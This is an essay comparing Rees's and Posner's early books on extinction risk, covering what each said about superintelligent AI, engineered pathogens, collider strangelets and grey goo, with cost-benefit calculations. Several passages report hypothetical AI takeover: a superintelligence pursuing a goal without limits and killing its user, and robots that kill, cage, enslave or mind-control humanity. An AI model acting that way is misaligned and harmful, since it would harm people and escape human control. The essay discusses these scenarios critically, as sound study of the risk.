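# Martin Rees's Our Final Century and Richard Posner's Catastrophe: what two early books on extinction risk said about AI

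## The two books, their authors and the debate they entered

The British astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Both books are for general readers and discuss events that could end civilisation or kill every human being. The chance of the latter is called extinction risk. Rees and Posner both included machines more intelligent than people among the dangers, but gave more space to other hazards, such as engineered disease and accidents in particle accelerators. There was little earlier writing on the subject, and many readers regarded the whole topic as science fiction.

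### The authors

Rees was born in York in 1942 and has spent most of his career at Cambridge. He was one of the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, including when the book appeared. In 2005 he became president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

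Posner joined the law faculty of the University of Chicago in 1969. His *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973) helped establish law and economics, a field that uses economic theory to judge legal rules. In 1981 President Reagan appointed him to the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, one of the federal courts directly below the Supreme Court. He was its chief judge from 1993 to 2000 and retired in 2017, having written some 3,300 opinions (University of Chicago Law School, *Law School Mourns the Passing of Richard A. Posner*, 2026). He died on 10 November 2026, aged 87. A study from 2000 found that he was the most-cited legal scholar of the second half of the twentieth century, with almost twice the citations of the runner-up, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, according to a newspaper obituary quoted by the political scientist Daniel Drezner in *Richard Posner, R.I.P* (2026).

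Posner was a judge, but it was less odd than it sounds for him to write about asteroids and killer viruses. Frank Easterbrook, who sat with him on the Seventh Circuit for 32 years, recalled in the University of Chicago Law School's *The Many Sides of Richard Posner* (2026) that Posner believed economics could analyse everything, including the inner life of families.

The standing of Rees and Posner mattered because the subject had little of its own. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the software engineer Bill Joy (2000) recalled that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction until the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him in a hotel bar that they were a near-term possibility. The publisher's description of Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) begins with the complaint that people dismiss the disasters it covers as "the stuff of science fiction". Posner also lectured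 on the book at Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington. RFF's write-up of the lecture, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, opened with the remark that stopping asteroids should not be a job only for action heroes like Bruce Willis.

Rees's and Posner's reputations could draw attention to extinction risk, but they were weak evidence about the hazards. An astronomer has professional knowledge of asteroids and some of particle physics, but much less of viruses or computers. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees (2015) called scientists rotten forecasters, often worse than science fiction writers. Posner was an expert in a method for weighing dangers, not in any of the dangers. That was enough to interest Baruch Fischhoff, a specialist in how people judge risk. In his review, *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues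 in Science and Technology, he called Posner a leading intellectual of the time and wrote that he had wondered what insights Posner could bring to the field.

### Publication and titles

Rees called his book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher, Heinemann, removed the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, because, Rees joked, Americans seek instant gratification, or the opposite. In his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003) thought that the publishers clearly wanted to frighten readers. The British edition he reviewed had the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, after an estimate that Rees gives in the book.

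Basic Books published the American edition, Rees's *Our Final Hour*, in March 2003. Its subtitle describes a scientist's warning about "terror, error, and environmental disaster" and does not mention machines. In Britain, the September 2004 listing for Rees's *Our Final Century* has two questions as subtitles, one about whether civilisation will survive the century and the other about whether the human race will. Civilisation could collapse without killing everyone, so the two questions can have different answers, which affects how to read the fifty-fifty estimate.

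Oxford University Press published Posner's *Catastrophe* in November 2004. The book has 322 pages, and its four chapters cover what the catastrophic risks are, why so little is being done about them, how to evaluate them, and how to reduce them.

### What others had written

The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was, according to its publisher, the first comprehensive survey of ways in which humanity might die out. The risks it covers include nuclear war, pollution, nanotechnology, laboratory physics, computers and an unwillingness to rear children. His newspaper article *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996) described ordinary full-sized computers, rather than microscopic ones, as the main technological threat of the near future, because they controlled nuclear weapons and information systems that might break down. Leslie wrote that people working on artificial intelligence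 often expected computers to overtake humans within a century, and that several thought it might be good if computers then replaced everyone. He objected that nobody knew whether such machines would be conscious.

Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 30 percent. Part of his reason was the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the 1980s. By Leslie's reckoning, roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born is alive today. People alive now hold an ordinary place in human history if humanity dies out soon, but they are exceptionally early, perhaps among the first 0.01 percent of all humans, if it lasts for many more centuries. A hypothesis gains weight when it makes the observed facts less surprising, so the fact that we are alive now counts in favour of early extinction.

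Leslie's first guess at the risk, before he considered the argument, was 5 percent. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of living now gives 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for early extinction and 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 for long survival, which makes the probability of early extinction about 98 percent. Leslie raised his estimate only to 40 percent in the article, and to 30 percent in the book. His number is therefore a judgement influenced by the argument rather than the result of a formula. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, objected to this in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, his 1996 review of the book for Times Higher Education. He pointed out that actuaries have standard ways to combine several risks of death into one, and that Leslie had instead reported what he felt "inclined to say".

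Joy's essay reached a different readership through the technology magazine *Wired*, which published it in April 2000. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He wrote about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of molecules). Joy argued that the products of all three can copy themselves, so one robot or engineered organism can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. He also feared that small groups could use these technologies, because they might require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. Joy thought computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and cited Leslie's 30 percent as one measure of the danger.

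Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since companies were developing the new technologies for profit and inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden from legitimate work on an unprecedented scale.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term is wider than extinction risk. It would include a permanent world dictatorship that blocked most of what humanity could become, although people would still be alive. The definition excludes a world war from which humanity recovered, however many people it killed.

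Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, published the paper in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He ranked the causes of sudden extinction by rough probability and offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, one place above an engineered virus, and physics disasters were much lower. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

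Bostrom was surprised at how little systematic work existed on extinction risk. He suggested that this was because the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, the topic was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and people disliked thinking about it. He also worried that people may judge a scenario plausible because it resembles stories they know. Sudden extinction with no heroes or survivors makes a poor film, so on this view science fiction could lead people to overestimate the chance of battles with robots and underestimate the chance of quiet extinction.

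At the end of the decade, Bostrom still counted only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk in *The Future of Humanity*: the books by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and his own paper. He noted that the alarm in all four might partly reflect who chooses to write about the topic, since people who think the threats are small have less reason to publish.

Organised work on AI safety was smaller still. In 2003 it consisted of little more than the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit with a handful of staff, founded in 2000, and scattered people who wrote papers and argued on mailing lists. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did not open until 2005.

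### Four hazards that both books discuss

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Posner writes of "superintelligent robots". Such a machine could be dangerous without malice. In an example from Bostrom, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its designers had given it a goal without the limits a human listener would have taken for granted.

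Joy described two slower routes. The first came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. The second came from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose reasoning Joy found hard to dismiss. In it, people hand over more and more decisions to machines because machines decide better, until society depends on them so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide.

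Genetic engineering might let someone give a pathogen a disastrous combination of properties, such as a long symptomless period and a high death rate. Rees calls an accidental release of a dangerous organism bioerror and a deliberate one bioterror. Bostrom gave the example of Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had published their work openly.

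Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, imagined microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from whatever material surrounds them. In the "grey goo" scenario, such machines escape control and consume all living matter. Leslie thought the technology was another two or three centuries away, while Joy expected the enabling breakthrough within about 20 years. Bostrom worried less about an accident than an attack, because careful engineers could design machines that needed a rare chemical to run or stopped working after any mutation.

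Protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called quarks. Physicists have speculated that quarks could also form a denser substance, strange matter, and that a small lump of it, a strangelet, might be more stable than an ordinary atomic nucleus. If a particle accelerator made a strangelet that attracted nuclei, the strangelet could convert each nucleus it touched into more strange matter and keep growing. According to the publisher's description of Posner's *Catastrophe*, the result would be a hyperdense Earth 100 metres across.

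Physicists generally expect strange matter to repel ordinary nuclei, which would stop its growth at once. Cosmic rays have also struck matter throughout the Earth's history, with more energy than accelerators reach, without destroying the planet. Leslie objected that cosmic rays might make strangelets only in tiny lumps high in the atmosphere, where they would decay before touching enough matter to grow. Bostrom thought the disaster impossible on the best current theories, but noted that physicists run experiments because they do not fully know what will happen.

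### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If one kind of industrial accident is certain to kill 1,000 people every year, its expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If an exotic accident has a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, and six billion people are alive (roughly the world's population in 2003), its expected loss is 6,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 6,000 deaths a year. By this measure the exotic accident is six times as serious, although it will almost certainly not happen in any given person's lifetime.

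The expected loss depends heavily on the probability, which is usually the least certain part. If the true chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would fall to six deaths a year and the industrial accident would deserve far more attention. The expected loss also depends on what counts as damage. The figure of six billion leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and including them makes the expected loss much larger at the same probability. Leslie thought it bad philosophy to leave them out, and complained of colleagues who taught that merely possible people have no right to be born.

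## What Rees's book said about AI, biotechnology and physics experiments

In the twentieth century, only a few governments had the power to destroy civilisation. Near the end of the book, Rees writes that new sciences "will soon empower small groups, even individuals" with the kind of leverage over society that nuclear weapons give a nation. The fear of retaliation that can restrain a government may not restrain a fanatic who is ready to die.

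In a newspaper article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), Rees imagined a doomsday machine with millions of "independent fingers on the button", so that one person's mistake or irrational act could kill everyone. He suspected that the world would become too unstable to reach this point, like a very tall house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause something as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Repeated attacks might frighten and disrupt society until it "corrodes and regresses".

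A few dangerous people would be enough to make a disaster likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people are able to cause a disaster, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. The argument assumes that attack stays easier than defence. If vaccines and detection improved as fast as the means of attack, having more people able to cause a disaster would not necessarily lead to more disasters.

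### Superhuman machines

Rees mentions superintelligent computers early in the book. A reader's notes on page 6, posted on Goodreads, list them alongside nanomachines, next to a passage in which Rees warns that the "downside" of new technology could be graver than the threat of nuclear devastation. He returns to the subject in "Technology Shock", the second of fourteen chapters, where he estimates that a powerful computer of the time had about as much processing power as an insect's brain. Another reader's list of the ways the world could end in the book includes machines taking over, citing page 17.

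In a lecture in London in June 2004, *Science in a Complex World*, Rees said that if computers became more intelligent than people, they could design still more intelligent computers and would also take over scientific discovery, so humans would need to build only the first one. Technical change might then accelerate towards what some futurologists call a singularity. The British statistician I. J. Good had published this argument in 1965, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in the 1990s. Rees named neither in the lecture, and attributed the idea to "rather flaky futurologists" in California. The book names Kurzweil and Joy. It calls Kurzweil a "guru", according to a review on the website Fourmilab (2003), which complained that Rees labelled people according to whether he approved of them.

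In the lecture, Rees called the singularity "probably science fiction" but added that nobody could be sure. He gave no date for it, and made predictions only for the next 20 years or so, about smaller circuits and instant communication through virtual reality. He also considered computing mostly beneficial. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he described miniaturisation and information technology as benign because they could improve people's lives without using more raw materials.

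Rees saw machines as possible successors to humanity as well as a danger. He compared people today with the first aquatic animals to crawl onto land. If something had killed those animals, land animals might never have evolved, and human extinction could likewise cut off an immense "post-human potential". In his newspaper article, he suggested that "exotic machines" might one day help to spread life through the galaxy. Being replaced by machines therefore need not mean losing everything Rees valued. That would depend largely on what the machines were like, including whether they were conscious, which was Leslie's worry.

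AI probably takes up fewer than ten of the 228 pages in *Our Final Century*. The chapters on terror, error and how to control them run from about page 41 to page 88, roughly a fifth of the book, and most of their examples are biological. None of the listed chapter titles mentions machines, and the publisher's description names engineered viruses, nanomachines and particle collisions, but not AI. The book's main argument is about what a dangerous or careless person could do with a powerful tool, so it doesn't apply well to AI, because machines that took over would be acting for themselves.

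### Why biotechnology came first

In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for The Independent, Turney (2003) wrote that bioerror and bioterror alarmed Rees most because engineered viruses were closer to reality than the book's other speculative dangers. In his 2004 lecture, Rees quoted a US National Academy of Sciences report warning that "just a few individuals with specialised skills" could make many kinds of lethal biological weapon cheaply and easily. Scientists had already published the genomes of many pathogens.

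Rees's example of bioterror was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had also searched unsuccessfully for the Ebola virus in Africa. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, reported Rees's view that such a group could by then make the virus in a home laboratory, with ingredients bought over the internet. Computers had allowed amateurs to do useful astronomy, but Rees was much less comfortable with skilled amateur biotechnologists.

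Rees's example of bioerror was the Australian mousepox experiment, in which researchers added the gene for interleukin-4, a protein that increased the production of antibodies but suppressed the animals' immune systems. Rees also thought an outbreak could do great damage without killing very many people. He expected media coverage to spread so much fear that even a relatively mild smallpox epidemic would disrupt ordinary life worldwide.

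### The bet on a million deaths

In 2002 Rees publicly bet $1,000 that bioerror or bioterror would kill a million people by 2020. Turney wrote that Rees hoped to lose but expected to win. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017 for $400, with the money going to charity. Pinker argued that people overestimate the chance of disasters they can easily imagine.

Their agreement was more precise than the prediction in the book. According to the science writer Matt Ridley (2024), Rees would win if a single case of bioterror or bioerror caused "one million casualties" within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Casualties" usually includes people who are injured or seriously ill, so this condition was probably easier to meet than one requiring a million deaths.

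Covid-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020, so the result of the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory, which would make the pandemic a bioerror, and Pinker wins if it spread naturally from animals to people. The deadline passed without a settlement because the virus's origin was still unresolved, as the columnist Ross Douthat explained in an article quoted in Grunberg's *On paternalism*.

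The bet was still unsettled in early December 2024, when Ridley expected one of the two men to pay by the end of the month. He thought Rees would probably have to pay, and that this would be the wrong result. Rees feared that identifying a culprit for the pandemic would worsen relations between the United States and China. Even a clear win for Rees would be weak evidence about extinction, since a million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide.

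### The Brookhaven collider

The chapter "Extreme risks: a Pascalian wager" covers accidents that physicists considered almost impossible. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashed gold nuclei together to recreate conditions from just after the Big Bang. In 1999, before it started, a reader asked Scientific American whether it could create miniature black holes that would devour the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek's reply dismissed this but suggested that the collisions might create strangelets. Newspapers reported the story, and Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked a team of physicists to review the danger.

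Physicists had considered accelerator disasters before. Kapusta (2008) reports in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that, because of one earlier scare, the FBI's Unabomber watch list included the people who wrote a 1993 article about experiments at Berkeley.

Robert Jaffe and colleagues published the Brookhaven findings in 2000 as *Review of speculative 'disaster scenarios' at RHIC*. They argued that a strangelet would be dangerous only if four things were all true:

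- Large strangelets are stable.
- Medium-sized strangelets survive long enough to grow.
- Strangelets have a negative charge, so that they attract nuclei, which are positive.
- The collider can produce medium-sized strangelets.

The reviewers thought all four unlikely. They knew of no plausible reason to believe that strangelets would be negatively charged, and especially none to believe that the collider could make ones of the right size. The Danish physicist Jes Madsen later calculated that medium-sized strangelets would be positively charged and so would repel nuclei. A news report, *The world is safe from strangelets*, concluded that this work had removed the remaining doubts.

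The reviewers also relied on the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic rays. It has almost no atmosphere, so the rays hit solid ground, which helps answer Leslie's objection about strangelets made high in the Earth's atmosphere. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet would fly off at great speed and might break apart, while a head-on collision between two beams could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The argument therefore needs some assumptions about how strangelets behave, which the reviewers called minimal.

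The most extreme scenario was that a collision could make empty space collapse into a different state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had estimated how many high-energy collisions cosmic rays had already caused. If such collisions could trigger a collapse, one would have done so long ago.

One reader's review of Rees gives the chance of a disaster at RHIC as perhaps one in 50 million. That figure is an upper bound on the strangelet risk, based on evidence from natural collisions, and the true risk could be far smaller or zero. With six billion people alive, a risk of exactly one in 50 million would mean 120 expected deaths. Rees asked whether such odds were good enough when all life on Earth was at stake. Posner later estimated the cost of the same danger in money.

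Rees also asked "who should decide, and how", whether to go ahead with experiments like this one. The people at risk had no choice and might gain nothing. He argued that experiments whose only purpose is to understand nature should meet very strict safety requirements. The laboratory's own director had commissioned the Brookhaven review, and physicists wrote it. Raising the subject outside the laboratory could be awkward. One physicist's essay on collider risks, posted to the mailing list nettime (2001), thanked several colleagues without naming them, so that nobody would think they agreed with it.

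The physicist Robert Park thought this was the most important question in the book, but in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, *End of the world?*, he also warned against too much caution. He wrote that people can imagine a disaster resulting from almost any experiment, and that slowing science down also does harm. For example, if HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients developed AIDS, and many more people would have died.

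### Grey goo and tiny probabilities

Rees accepted that grey goo was very unlikely and that self-copying nanomachines might be impossible to build. He compared the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that betting on God's existence is rational even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Likewise, a tiny chance of killing everyone could have a large expected loss.

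Park put the risk of grey goo at zero. He argued that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they have not consumed the Earth because they run out of food. They can use only some materials and cannot easily travel to find more food. Park thought nanomachines would have the same problem.

This is a good reason to doubt that grey goo would spread without limit, but it does not rule it out. Grey goo machines are supposed to consume a wider range of materials than bacteria can. According to a reader's summary, Rees's book also considers machines that capture sunlight more efficiently than plants and outcompete all other life. These would not need nearby food for energy, though they would still need raw materials.

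Park's warning about imaginary disasters is a stronger objection to Rees's reasoning. If a large enough loss can justify concern at any probability, then any invented catastrophe deserves attention. Avoiding this requires evidence that limits how likely a catastrophe could be. Physicists had such evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, and Park had bacteria as a rough comparison for nanomachines, but there is no similar natural record for superhuman computers.

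### What the fifty-fifty estimate means

In the book's best-known sentence, quoted by Park, Rees gives "our present civilization on Earth" a fifty-fifty chance at best of lasting until 2100. He told Vision that he meant a 50 percent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought human extinction unlikely. He wrote in the New Statesman in 2014 that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

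Many accounts nevertheless present the estimate as a 50 percent chance of extinction. The book-trade description of Rees's book gives the odds that "our species will survive", and an online abstract also refers to humanity's chance of surviving. King wrote in his review that humankind had no more than a 50-50 chance of lasting another 100 years. Mind Matters (2018) quoted Rees as saying that humans were unlikely to wipe themselves out and treated this as a retreat from "50-50 annihilation", although he had told Vision the same thing years earlier.

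Other writers reported Rees's estimate correctly. Turney, Tickell and Ostertag (2020), in *Better Long*, all referred to civilisation. Physics Today's *From Here to Infinity* described the estimate as a 50 percent chance of getting through the century without a disastrous setback. The publishers encouraged the misreading, and so did Rees, who discusses whether life has any future at all immediately after giving the odds for civilisation.

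Turney called the estimate "pretty much guesswork". In his 2004 lecture, Rees mentioned that some people, including the former US defence secretary Robert McNamara, had put the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War at about 20 percent. If that was the risk over 40 years, the risk over a century at the same rate would be 1 − 0.8^2.5, or about 43 percent, which makes Rees's estimate less extreme than it looks. Rees thought the nuclear danger had fallen for the time being, but he expected new technologies to add to it. McNamara's number was also a guess, so the calculation shows only that the two are consistent. Rees's estimate combines every hazard, so it cannot be used to work out how likely he thought an AI disaster was.

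### Rees's remedies

Rees rejected Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research. He argued in the lecture that most discoveries have both good and bad uses, and that scientists often cannot predict either. The inventors of the laser did not foresee that surgeons would use it to repair eyes. He preferred to direct more money towards safer and more useful science, such as renewable energy, and to restrict experiments that could release a dangerous pathogen or create conditions unknown in nature. He wanted scientists to feel responsible for the uses of their work, as parents care about what happens to their grown children. He also hoped that a fairer society would produce fewer embittered people.

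Some of the options in the book are much more drastic. One reader's list of its solutions includes constant surveillance of everyone and drugs to pacify people. Turney wrote that Rees wanted readers to prepare for a level of surveillance that only police states had previously imposed.

Rees doubted that regulation would work worldwide, and feared that it would be as hard to enforce as the drug laws. Tickell agreed that strict control of scientists would rarely be practical, and added that measures against terrorism create almost as many problems as they solve. In the earlier example of a million people, rules that stopped nine in ten of them would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but the chance of a disaster within ten years would still be 63 percent.

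Turney found Rees's account of the danger compelling and expected serious thought about solutions to follow. But he saw little cause for hope in the book beyond its suggestions of narrowing the gap between rich and poor and accepting more surveillance. He also complained that the later part lost focus as Rees turned to cosmology and the search for extraterrestrial life.

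## What Posner's book said about AI, and the calculations that left it out

While Rees gave odds for civilisation as a whole, Posner tried to put a money value on particular dangers, so that governments could compare the cost of a disaster with the cost of preventing it. He gave no overall number, though he rated the risk of extinction "significant", as Bostrom (2009) noted.

His first chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, separates natural catastrophes from three kinds that people cause. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review for economists, points out that Posner goes on to analyse one danger from each class:

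- Natural catastrophes: the impact of a large asteroid.
- Scientific accidents: the strangelet scenario.
- Other unintended catastrophes: abrupt global warming.
- Deliberate catastrophes: bioterrorism.

Posner sets most other dangers aside. He considers earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics too small to threaten humanity. Grey goo and superintelligent machines could be big enough, but Parson reports that Posner drops them because they would need decades more scientific progress. He therefore includes AI in his survey of the dangers but leaves it out of his calculations.

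### Superintelligent robots

Posner discusses the robots on pages 41 and 42, among the scientific accidents. According to Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, Posner compares them to genetically modified salmon, which might escape and outcompete wild salmon. Robots could be superior to humans in the same Darwinian sense. The modified salmon could replace the wild ones without any hostility, so the comparison is close to Moravec's fear that robots would win a competition for resources.

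Posner's other comparison was with chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Posner wrote that chess "is modeled on war", and that robots "several generations from now" might be able to defeat any country. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because chess allows only a limited number of moves and the players do not run short of resources. Stone added that both chess players can see the whole board, whereas armies have to guess what the enemy is doing. Stone thought poker was a better model of war, and poker programs were still a long way from beating experts.

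In the best-known sentence of the passage, which Slate's *Risky Business* quotes, Posner warns that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". He adds that they might use mind control to prevent a revolt, as in *The Matrix*. Only killing everyone would be extinction, though permanent captivity would be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. The scenario's resemblance to a film is a reason to treat it with caution, as Bostrom had warned.

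"Several generations" is vague, because several human generations would take most of a century or more, but several generations of robots could pass much faster. Posner thought the main obstacle to building a computer with the abilities of a human brain was software, not hardware. Stone suspected that Posner was overestimating the difficulty, and cited Moravec's prediction that computers would be able to reason by 2030 or 2040.

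Stone also argued that a machine would not have to be conscious to be dangerous. He guessed that Posner might disagree, but quoted nothing from the book to support this. The chess comparison suggests that Posner's argument does not depend on consciousness, since Deep Blue won by calculating moves, whether or not it experienced anything.

Reviewers disagreed about how seriously Posner took the danger. Parson wrote that Posner dismissed it quickly but discussed it long enough to show his fondness for post-apocalyptic fiction. In *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006), a libertarian attack on the book, Huebert wrote that the prospect "disturbed" Posner. The publisher's description, as given by the bookseller Labyrinth Books, lists conquest by robots among the dangers that "warrant serious thought".

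Parson's reading is closer to the text. Posner writes about what robots may do, places them several generations away, and gives neither a probability nor a cost. Huebert similarly claimed that Posner wanted people to be seriously concerned about grey goo, but Stone reports that Posner set it aside because nanotechnology lay in the distant future and people would have time to learn about it before responding.

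"Dismissed" is still a little too strong, since a danger can be real and decades away. Waiting makes sense if there will be a clear warning and people can then act quickly, but less sense if making the machines safe takes as long as building them.

### Near-gods

Posner also considered what would happen if technology went well. The economist David Friedman had suggested that scientific progress might turn people into more or less immortal "near-gods". In a passage reproduced in the online quotation collection *Richard Posner*, Posner replied that this "could be thought itself a form of extinction rather than a boon". He reasoned that people say early hominids died out, not that they became us, and a near-god might differ from a present-day human as much as we differ from those hominids.

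This is almost the opposite of Rees's view that extinction would be a tragedy partly because it would cut off a post-human future. It also fits badly with Posner's method, which measures the loss from extinction by the number of deaths. If everyone became a near-god and nobody died, the loss by that measure would be zero.

### The price of extinction

Economists estimate the value of a life from how much money people accept in return for small risks. If workers demand an extra $7,000 to take a job with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the value is $7,000 divided by 1/1,000, or $7 million per life. Posner took $7 million as the average estimate, but thought it was too high for the rarest catastrophes because it came from wealthy countries and from risks much larger than the yearly chance of extinction. He also argued that people accept tiny risks for almost nothing. For probabilities below about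 one in a million, he used $50,000 per life.

There were about six billion people alive. Posner doubled this as a crude allowance for people who would never be born, and multiplied the result by the value of a life:

12,000,000,000 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

In a Mises Daily review, Huebert called this figure perhaps the greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum of Posner's kind of economics. The figure is strange, but a government that decides how much to spend on preventing extinction is putting a price on it, at least implicitly.

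The doubling, which adds one future person for each living one, is more open to question. Posner cites an estimate by the physicist Adrian Kent that 100 quadrillion people could live before the Sun destroys the Earth, which is about 17 million for each person alive. Posner pointed out that counting them all equally would leave the present generation with almost nothing for itself. The usual alternative is discounting, which gives less weight to a loss the later it comes. But at 5 percent a year, a single death next year outweighs a billion deaths five centuries from now. Posner found no satisfactory middle position between the two, and his doubling is a rough compromise.

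### The collider calculation

Posner used the $600 trillion to ask whether the collider at Brookhaven was worth running. It cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to operate. He expected it to run for ten years and discounted future costs and benefits at 3 percent, which brings the operating costs to $1.1 billion and the total cost to $1.7 billion. He assumed that the research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the ten years. Without any risk of disaster, the collider would produce a net benefit of $400 million.

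He then assumed that the yearly chance of a strangelet disaster was 1 in 10 million. The expected loss is $600 trillion ÷ 10,000,000, or $60 million a year. Over ten years, this comes to about $500 million after discounting, which turns the net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

The probability was Posner's own compromise between safety reviews at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Parson notes that he relied on an early draft of the Brookhaven figures. Both teams had calculated upper bounds, and the result changes completely depending on which bound goes into the sum:

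| Yearly chance of disaster | Source | Expected loss over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, revised middle case | $10 billion | Loss of about $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's assumption | $500 million | Loss of $100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN | $10 million | Gain of $390 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, lowest case | $10,000 | Gain of $400 million |

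The break-even point is a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 12 million, so Posner's answer would have changed if he had assumed a risk only about a fifth lower. Reason magazine complained that Posner did not mention, in a 2005 talk, later calculations that made a disaster look far less likely.

The value of the research is just as uncertain. Posner later suggested that it might be close to zero. If it were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even if it posed no risk.

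### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

Often nobody knows the probability of a disaster well enough to calculate an expected loss. Posner therefore worked backwards, using what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is clearly much higher, the spending is probably too low.

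The United States was spending about $4 million a year on finding and tracking asteroids. For an asteroid that would kill everyone, the implied yearly probability is:

$4 million ÷ $600 trillion = 1 in 150 million

Scientists estimated that an asteroid of that size, about ten kilometres across, strikes every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looks roughly right. An asteroid two kilometres across would kill perhaps 1.5 billion people, but the yearly chance of an impact is much higher, at about 1 in 250,000. Posner valued these lives at $2 million each, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion and the yearly probability implied by the spending 1 in 750 million. The actual chance is 3,000 times higher, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

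Oddly, in Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone, because he used a different value for a life in each case.

Posner did not apply the method to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the world spent $1 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. Dividing that by a loss of $600 trillion gives an implied probability of 1 in 600 million a year. Parson gets the same figure for the collider by assuming the same spending. If the real chance were one in a million a year, the expected loss would be $600 million a year, or 600 times the spending.

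A constant yearly probability suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid is about as likely to strike this year as in any other, but no machine in 2004 could have taken over the world, so spending then would have prepared for a later danger. Posner's discounting can account for the delay. At 3 percent a year, a loss 50 years away counts for 23 percent of its full value, so a one in a million chance of extinction at that date has an expected loss of about $137 million. The delay makes the danger less urgent, but does not by itself justify leaving it out of the calculations.

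### Parson's objections

Parson objected that Posner compared total spending with the total loss instead of asking how much good the next dollar would do. If nothing can reduce a danger, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible it is, and if a cheap measure can remove the danger entirely, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

He made the point with a formula. Let E be the spending, L the loss and P the probability. Suppose that increasing E by 1 percent always reduces P by *a* percent. The total cost, E + P × L, is then lowest when:

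E ÷ L = *a* × P

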